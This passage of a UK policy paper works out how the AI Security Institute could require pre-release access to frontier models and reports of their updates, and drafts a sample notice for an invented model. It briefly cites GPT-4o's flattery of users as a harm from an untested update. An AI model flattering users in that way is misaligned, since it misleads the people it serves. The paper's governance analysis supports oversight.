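Section 258A of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* inserted, is the closest existing model for how developers would report changes. It came into force on 20 June 2025. It deals with the risk that a telecommunications company redesigns a service and can no longer help investigators who have a warrant. The Secretary of State can serve a notice requiring the company to report planned changes of specified kinds "a reasonable time before" making them.

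The UK government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024) says that advance notice gives officials time to understand a change's impact. The duty to notify doesn't allow ministers to prevent the change, according to a Home Office statement cited in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. But ministers can ask a court for an injunction if a company fails to report a change.

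An access notice could define changes the way section 258A does. Under that section, regulations list the kinds of change that a notice may cover, and each notice specifies which of them the company must report. The regulations can also describe changes by their effect on the company's ability to help investigators. Regulations for AI could cover any change likely to make AISI's earlier results unreliable. Before serving a notice under section 258A, ministers must consult the company and consider the notice's likely cost and the number of users, which would be sensible for AI too.

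Section 258A's phrase "a reasonable time" is too vague for a developer that releases an update every month, because it could mean two days or six weeks. The section also sets no deadline for officials to respond. The company must keep the notice secret unless ministers give permission, which may suit surveillance but would be excessive for model testing. AISI and the developer need to protect technical details, but customers could safely know that a test was under way.

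Borrowing from section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* would improve the content of the report. A platform must carry out a further assessment of the risk from illegal content before it makes "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation", and Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* confirms that the assessment must be complete before the change is made. The assessment concerns the impact of the proposed change, so the platform doesn't have to redo its whole risk assessment. A developer could write a similarly narrow assessment of a new tool or a looser filter.

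This duty would not be enough on its own, because section 9(4) doesn't require the platform to tell Ofcom beforehand or wait for an answer. It also doesn't define what counts as significant. A developer under the same rule could assess its own update, conclude that the risk was low and release it the same day.

The developer's report to AISI should therefore contain:

- the hashes of the old and new versions, and the new settings
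- a description of the change and the reason for classifying it as material
- the new scores on the named tests, next to those of the last tested version
- the developer's assessment of what the change could do
- the planned release date and the manager responsible

### AISI's answer and the deadline

AISI would not require a test if the report settled the matter. It would choose a one-week test if the change affected one filter or one subject, and a two-week test if scores had risen in several subjects or a much larger group of people was about to get the model. If a one-week test produced worrying results, AISI could extend it once, to two weeks, by giving written reasons.

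The developer could not release the change during the test. Afterwards, it could release it regardless of what AISI had found, unless officials persuaded it to wait or had a separate power to stop the release.

The three days would start when AISI received a complete report. Officials should have one working day to identify anything missing, because otherwise they could postpone the deadline indefinitely by asking for more information. The time allowed for a test would stop running if the access provided by the developer failed, as happened when a configuration fault prevented AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

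If developers had to wait for AISI's reply before a release, they would bear the risk of it not answering, and a short-staffed institute could hold up a product for months without making a decision that anyone could challenge. The public would bear the risk of an untested change if developers could go ahead without a reply. The existing rules give little guidance. A casino doesn't need a reply from the Commission to release a game, but an independent test house must have finished testing it and the Commission must have the report.

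If AISI misses its deadline, it is better to let the developer release the change, because only AISI can prevent its own delay. The Act could provide: "If AISI has not answered within three working days of receiving a complete report, the recipient may release the change." The Act should also say that AISI's silence does not count as approval. AISI could still test the change later, and the developer would remain responsible for any harm and for the accuracy of its report.

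Publishing a model's weights needs a longer deadline, perhaps 30 days, because a test after release would come too late to be of much use.

### Urgent repairs

Suppose someone publishes a way round a model's safeguards, and 40 people a day use it to get dangerous answers. The developer has a repair ready on Monday. Under the ordinary procedure, AISI could answer on Thursday and finish a one-week test the following Thursday. By then, people would have obtained about 400 more dangerous answers.

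An emergency route with a 24-hour deadline would reduce that to about 40, but even AISI's automated tests take a few days. In 24 hours it could do little more than read the report and try some saved prompts on the repaired version, and it would need staff on call at weekends. The deadline would also have to be set in hours, not working days, because three working days from Thursday 24 December 2026 would end on New Year's Eve.

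If the developer released an urgent repair first and reported it within 24 hours, the repair would not be delayed. But a hurried repair might create a new fault, or a developer might call an ordinary update urgent to avoid a test. Both risks would be smaller if a repair counted as urgent only when it fixed a fault in a version people already use and changed nothing else. OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards before its launch would not have qualified, because a delay would have left no customers exposed.

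Reporting afterwards is therefore the better rule for repairs that only restrict the model, such as a stricter filter or a disabled tool. It also suits a return to a version AISI has already tested, which officials can confirm by comparing hashes. A repair that needs new weights is riskier because retraining can change other behaviour, so the 24-hour route is worth the delay. The developer can often disable the affected feature while it waits.

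Gambling regulation is stricter about repairs. An update that corrects a rare error in how a game calculates bonus winnings is major and needs an outside test before release. The operator can take the game offline in the meantime with little harm to anyone. Switching off an AI system may be harder. Participants in the MHRA workshop pointed out that a health service may find it unrealistic to go back to working without one, because staffing and workflows have changed. They also wanted clearer guidance on when bug fixes and security updates become significant changes, so medical regulation doesn't yet offer a rule to copy.

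An urgent repair should still be tested later. The developer could send a full report within ten working days of the release, and AISI could then choose a test as usual while customers kept using the repaired version.

### Twelve updates a year

Developers have a strong objection to any duty to wait. If a model gets 12 updates a year and AISI tests each for two weeks, testing takes 24 weeks, so British customers would spend almost half the year using an older version after a newer one was finished. Five developers with one such model each would need 120 weeks of testing a year, more than two teams could do even without a break. Developers might also save up their changes for one or two large releases, which would be harder to test and would delay improvements.

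Sorting the updates changes the total considerably. In the table, a short test takes one week and a full test takes two.

| How AISI treats the 12 updates | No test | Short test | Full test | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every time | 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Short test every time | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Half need no test | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Two-thirds need no test | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

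In the last row, five developers would need 25 weeks of testing in total, which one team could manage. Checking two minor updates a year for each developer would add ten weeks of officials' time but would not delay any release.

AISI's response time also adds to the delay. If the developer reports only the four updates that need a test and AISI takes three working days to answer each report, the wait for answers adds 2.4 weeks to the five weeks of testing. If AISI took ten working days each time, the wait would add eight weeks. The developer could avoid some of this delay by reporting while it was still running its own final checks.

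These mixes are invented, and nobody has published how a frontier model's updates would divide. Sorting also takes work, because the developer has to run the named tests on all new weights and keep the records. But gambling companies gained from a similar change in 2016, when an annual audit replaced outside testing of minor updates. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling* (2017), an official review of the cost estimate, put the saving at about £0.4 million a year across 18 operators, or roughly £22,000 each. Some of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from faster releases.

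### Delayed releases and untested changes

Even a short wait could do harm if it led developers to leave the UK out of a release. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on this. Its researchers listed 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared release in the UK and the EU with release in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

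The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the models in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26 per cent of its models in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. The researchers counted 68 cases. They apparently counted a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets, since 11 and 7 per cent of 375 are about 41 and 26. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

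Companies may prefer to blame a regulator in public than to admit that a product wasn't ready, so public sources could overstate the share of delays caused by regulation. Euronews (2026) reported that technology companies commonly cite the EU's AI Act, Digital Markets Act and data protection rules. But GovAI found no strong evidence that any regulation other than data protection had caused delays. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

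Regulation seems to have delayed more models in the EU than in the UK, even though their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers think this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If they are right, developers respond to uncertainty as well as to the rules, which is a good reason to give AISI a short, fixed deadline.

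The study gives some support to the government's fear that developers will withhold models, since they evidently have done so before. But the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Neither market required official testing before release, so the study's results cannot be used to predict how developers would react to an access notice. The study also counted new models. A developer may be less willing to withhold a monthly update from one country, because it would have to keep an old version running there.

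There seems to be no comparable count of the harm from untested changes. Release dates are public, but an injury or a cyber attack is hard to trace to one update. Known cases, such as the later Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-4o's flattery, show that the risk is real but not how large it is.

The procedure would probably have caught the new checkpoint but not the flattery, because OpenAI could honestly have classified the GPT-4o update as minor and released it at once. The Gambling Commission requires casinos to monitor games after release and investigate complaints about fairness, partly because "errors can evade testing". Developers should do the same, and report to AISI any serious fault they introduced in a minor update.

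AISI could publish yearly figures on how many changes developers reported, how many it tested, how often it missed the deadline and how many faults came from updates it had not tested. Ministers would then have evidence for changing the time limits or reclassifying a type of change from minor to material.

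## A worked notice for an invented model

The notice below is addressed to an invented company, Tarnbeck Ltd, and covers its invented model, Lapwing 2. It assumes an Act that Parliament has not passed. Tarnbeck trains its models in Leeds, so a British court could enforce the notice against it.

In reality, officials still have to negotiate. Narayan told MPs on 12 October that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to keep AISI's early access, and that AISI was now testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may not help. According to Smith, it could reach a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model, but a model that nobody outside the developer uses yet may not qualify. The Bill was also still before Parliament.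 Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered Lords amendments on 24 November and that peers were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### The notice

> This notice is served on Tarnbeck Ltd on Monday 13 March 2028 to find out whether Lapwing 2 could help someone carry out a serious cyber or biological attack, and whether its safeguards would prevent this. **Clause 1 (the model).** This notice covers any general-purpose model that Tarnbeck's group trains with more than 10^26 computing operations and plans to make available to anyone outside the group before 13 March 2029. Tarnbeck calls the first of these Lapwing 2. Clauses 6 and 7 also apply to later versions from the same initial training run, under any name.

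A notice that identified the model only as "Lapwing 2" would be shorter, but Tarnbeck could give that name to different weights. Officials could not specify a checkpoint in March because Tarnbeck had not yet made the one it would release.

> **Clause 2. What Tarnbeck must supply.** At least seven weeks before the planned release, Tarnbeck must give AISI access to a helpful-only version of its latest checkpoint. At least three weeks before the release, it must give AISI access to the release candidate in each configuration it plans to offer, a helpful-only version made from the release candidate, and any other model that will answer some of the requests. AISI must be able to switch each safeguard on or off, train the model further, and use tools and a computing budget at least as good as a paying customer's. Tarnbeck must not log AISI's prompts. If Tarnbeck changes the release candidate, it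 must tell AISI within one working day.

The draft avoids the wording "a representative checkpoint" because Tarnbeck would then decide what was representative, and because the AI Security Institute says it is an open question how similar an early "proxy" model must be to the final one. The institute has also asked for the safeguard switches, the further training and the guarantee against logging.

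> Clause 3 (the record). For each version it supplies, Tarnbeck must give AISI two signed lists, one with the hash of every weights file and one with the settings. AISI may recalculate the hashes on the machines that run its tests, and may save the model's answers. Tarnbeck must keep each tested version in working order until this notice lapses. AISI must state which version and configuration produced each result.

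AISI could instead hold a copy of the weights, but that would give thieves a second place to steal them from. The duty on AISI follows Anthropic's practice in the 5.1 system card, where each section states which configuration the company evaluated.

> Clause 4 covers stronger internal versions. If anyone in Tarnbeck's group uses an unreleased version for 14 days, for any purpose including testing, Tarnbeck must report that version and its scores on the named tests within the next seven days. If it outscores the last version AISI tested by the margin in clause 6(a), AISI may demand access to both it and a helpful-only version of it. AISI may do this up to twice a year, and must test on Tarnbeck's premises.

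The wording "the most capable version in existence" would have a wider scope. The draft does not use it because one version can be better at building attacks and another at finding flaws, so Tarnbeck could not be sure which to hand over.

> **Clause 5. Check at release.** At least three days before release, a named senior manager must sign and send the final lists and explain every difference from the tested version. The first version Tarnbeck releases must be the one AISI received under clause 2, apart from changes clause 7 allows. After release, AISI may test the product through ordinary accounts without warning. If AISI asks, Tarnbeck must reopen any of those accounts it suspends.

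The draft does not require secure hardware, because the main providers do not yet sell a suitable service. Narayan said the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims, so a later notice might be able to require more.

> **Clause 6. Changes requiring fresh access.** Before releasing new weights, Tarnbeck must run each named test 42 times on them and 42 times on the last version AISI tested, under the same settings, and report every run. A change is material, and AISI may require fresh access, if:
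>
> - (a) the success rate on any named test differs between the two versions (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p < 0.05)
> - (b) for any group of users, the share of dangerous requests in AISI's private set that the safeguards block falls by at least five percentage points
> - (c) the model gets a kind of tool or a computing budget that the tested version lacked
> - (d) Tarnbeck opens the model to the general public for the first time, or publishes its weights, or
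> - (e) six months have passed since AISI last tested the model, and the model or its configuration has changed.

A single threshold for added training compute would be easier to apply. It would also have missed the August update described below.

> Clause 7: reporting times. Tarnbeck must report a material change before releasing it. AISI then has one working day to ask for anything missing. Once the report is complete, AISI has three working days, or 30 days if Tarnbeck plans to publish the weights, to choose no test, a one-week test or a two-week test. Tarnbeck may release the change when AISI declines to test, when the test ends, or when AISI misses its deadline. Tarnbeck may release an urgent repair at once if the repair fixes a fault in a released version and only restricts the model. It must report the repair within 24 hours and send a full report within ten working days. It must list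 all other changes once a month.

The draft sets a deadline for AISI to answer, because AISI could otherwise block a product by staying silent. The deadline is longer if Tarnbeck plans to publish the weights, because it could not take them back. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists this problem as a separate gap in UK law.

> Clause 8: lapse. This notice lapses at the end of 12 March 2029. Tarnbeck must keep its signed lists for two more years. Neither a completed test nor silence from AISI means the government has approved the model.

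A notice that ended at launch would not cover any later updates, and one with no end date would never require officials to reconsider whether they still needed it. The notice's last sentence reflects the AI Security Institute's view that the science is not yet developed enough for its tests to certify a model as safe.

### From the first checkpoint to the August update

| Date in 2028 | Tarnbeck | AISI |
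|---|---|---|
| 27 April, seven weeks before release | Supplies a helpful-only early checkpoint | Starts automated tests, and expert red-teaming in cyber security |
| 18 May | Starts a week of repairs | Reports what the red-teaming found |
| 25 May, three weeks before | Supplies the release candidate, its helpful-only version and the signed lists | Checks the hashes, tests the safeguards and repeats the most worrying cyber tests |
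| 8 June | Receives the results | Finishes testing |
| 12 June, three days before | Sends the final lists | Compares them with its own record |
| 15 June | Releases Lapwing 2 | Opens ordinary accounts in the following weeks |
| 3 August, seven weeks after | Reports an update | Has until 8 August to answer |

This gives AISI more time than outside testers have had in practice. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR started. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5. A developer used to such schedules might well ask for a shorter first stage.

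The AI Security Institute would waste much of the seven weeks if it designed its tests after the model arrived. It says it avoids this by documenting and approving its experiments, and drafting its reports of the results, before it starts work on a model. For Lapwing 2, it would need to finish this preparation between 13 March and 27 April.

On 12 June the hashes of the weights do not match. Tarnbeck explains that it has split the large files into smaller ones for its servers. AISI watches an engineer rejoin them, recalculates the hashes and gets the original values. The check takes an afternoon, and the launch goes ahead.

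By 3 August Tarnbeck has trained the model further and wants to release the new weights under the same name. The original training took 4 × 10^26 operations and the update added 6 × 10^25, or 15 per cent. In one named test, the model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The last tested version succeeds in 12 of 42 runs (29 per cent) and the update in 24 (57 per cent).

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.015 for this difference, and the simpler test for comparing two proportions gives 0.008. Both are well below the limit in clause 6(a).

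| Trigger | What happened | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 6(a), named tests | 12 of 42 became 24 of 42 | Yes |
| 6(b), looser safeguards | The filters did not change | No |
| 6(c), new tools or computing budget | None | No |
| 6(d), wider release | The same customers get the update | No |
| 6(e), six months | AISI finished its last test eight weeks ago | No |
| One-third more training compute, not used in this notice | 15 per cent more | No |

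Under a compute rule, Tarnbeck could have released the update without a test. Even two updates of this size would add only 30 per cent, which is less than a third. Under the notice, AISI answers on Tuesday 8 August and chooses a one-week test because the scores changed in only one subject. The test runs from 9 to 15 August, and Tarnbeck may release the update on 16 August whatever AISI finds.

If the update had succeeded 21 times, the simpler test would have given a p-value of 0.04 and Fisher's test 0.07. That could have led to an argument, so the notice has to name one test. It also has to require the results of every run. If Tarnbeck had run the old version a second time, got 17 successes and reported only that run, the p-value would have been 0.19 and the trigger would not have fired.

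The trigger also misses small gains. A true improvement from 30 to 40 per cent would set it off only about one time in ten. Further gains would add to that improvement, though, because each new version is compared with the last one tested. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so a low limit in the named tests could also hide part of an improvement.

### Five situations

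Suppose on 1 June, a week into the test of the release candidate, Tarnbeck finishes a stronger checkpoint and decides to launch it instead. It has to tell AISI within one working day, run the named tests and report any material change. If it reports the same day, AISI must answer by 6 June. A one-week test would end on 13 June, in time for the planned launch on 15 June, but a two-week test would delay the launch to 21 June. A similar late change may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that partners got that model's stronger checkpoint.

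Tarnbeck could dispute which version the new checkpoint should be compared with. AISI has not finished testing the release candidate, so "the last version AISI tested" might mean the early checkpoint from April. Tarnbeck could also say that it had not yet decided which version to launch, but clause 5 would still prevent it from launching a version that had not gone through the procedure.

In September, Tarnbeck offers the same weights to vetted biologists with looser safeguards. AISI's capability results still apply because the hashes of the weights have not changed. Clause 6(b) is triggered if the looser filters block at least five percentage points fewer of the dangerous requests, and AISI can then test only the biology safeguards. The clause covers "any group of users", so it does not matter that ordinary customers keep the old filters.

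The result depends heavily on which requests are in AISI's private set. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards are designed to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but that they trigger on fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch and let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Officials who considered such searches dangerous might say a similar change loosened the safeguards, while the developer might say it corrected them. The notice also gives AISI no way to test how well Tarnbeck vets the biologists, which may matter more than the filter.

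Renaming the model has almost no effect. If Tarnbeck relaunches Lapwing 2 as Lapwing Pro with the same weights and settings, it only has to add the new name to its monthly list. Officials may not need to change their paperwork, because the AI Security Institute uses code names for each main developer and each pre-release test. A dispute is more likely if another company sells the model under its own brand and adds its own filters. Clause 6(b) should specify whether Tarnbeck is responsible for safeguards that a reseller weakens, but it currently does not.

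An overnight repair to a filter is also simple at first. Someone publishes a way round the safeguards, and Tarnbeck tightens the filter at 2 a.m. on Wednesday 5 July, with immediate effect. Tarnbeck must report the repair by 2 a.m. on Thursday and send the full report by 19 July, and AISI can test the repaired filter while customers use it. According to Business Quarter, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would similarly require an initial notification of cyber incidents within 24 hours, but it would require a fuller report within 72 hours.

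The words "only restricts the model" are the weak point. Suppose the old filter refused a request and the repaired one passes it to an older model. Customers now get an answer instead of a refusal, so officials could say that the repair had loosened the safeguards. Developers do make such changes. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 records an updated description of the safeguard for work on developing frontier models, because that safeguard now transfers requests to an Opus model. A clearer rule would allow an urgent repair only if every affected request got a refusal or went to a model that AISI had already tested for that purpose.

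The last situation involves a better model that Tarnbeck never releases. On Monday 3 July, its engineers start using a version called Bittern to write code. The fourteenth day of use is 16 July, so Tarnbeck must report Bittern by 23 July. Bittern succeeds in 31 of 42 runs on the attack-building test, compared with 12 for the last tested version, so AISI may use one of its two yearly inspections to examine Bittern. The notice gives AISI no power to stop the engineers from using Bittern, whatever the inspection finds.

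Clause 4 has a gap. If Tarnbeck replaced Bittern with a slightly newer checkpoint every ten days, no single version would reach 14 days, so Tarnbeck would not have to report any of them. It might do this simply because it was still training the model. The clause should add up the days across successive checkpoints that the same staff use for the same work.

Testing Bittern could also weaken clause 6. If AISI had finished testing it before 3 August, Tarnbeck could argue that Bittern was "the last version AISI tested". The August update's 24 successes would not differ significantly from Bittern's 31 (p = 0.17), so Tarnbeck could release the update without a test. Officials can close this gap, and the one left by the unfinished June test, by changing that phrase to "the last version that AISI tested, or is testing, as a candidate for release".

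### Checklist for reviewing a draft notice

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Does the Act allow it? | A power that is in force and covers access to models, including versions that do not exist yet |
| Could the developer obey it without guessing? | Staff who had never spoken to officials could pick out the right version from the notice and its attachments |
| Does it give a reason? | A stated purpose that explains each version officials want |
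| Does it depend on a name? | The duties stay the same if the developer renames the model or puts new weights under the old name |
| Does it ask for too much? | It leaves out checkpoints and experiments that nobody will use |
| Which safeguards are on? | A separate answer for each version and each subject |
| Which models answer the requests? | It covers any older model that replies when a filter fires |
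| Are the tests realistic? | Officials get tools and a computing budget at least as good as a customer's |
| Can both sides later prove which version officials tested? | Hashes that officials have checked themselves, a full list of settings and saved answers |
| Does it reach internal versions? | "Use" includes testing, and the days add up across checkpoints |
| Is there time to fix faults? | Officials report early findings at least a week before they receive the release candidate |
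| Can the developer replace the candidate? | It must report the replacement, and a late decision does not avoid a test |
| What does it compare a change with? | The last version tested for release, with the number of runs and the statistical test stated |
| Does it catch changes that leave the weights alone? | Separate triggers for safeguards, tools, computing budget and new users |
| What if officials do not answer? | A fixed deadline, after which the developer may go ahead without any implied approval |
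| Can the developer make urgent repairs? | A narrow definition, immediate release and a later test |
| What if the developer publishes the weights? | A longer deadline, with testing before publication |
| When does it end, and what if the record is false? | A lapse date, a period for keeping records and a penalty in the Act |
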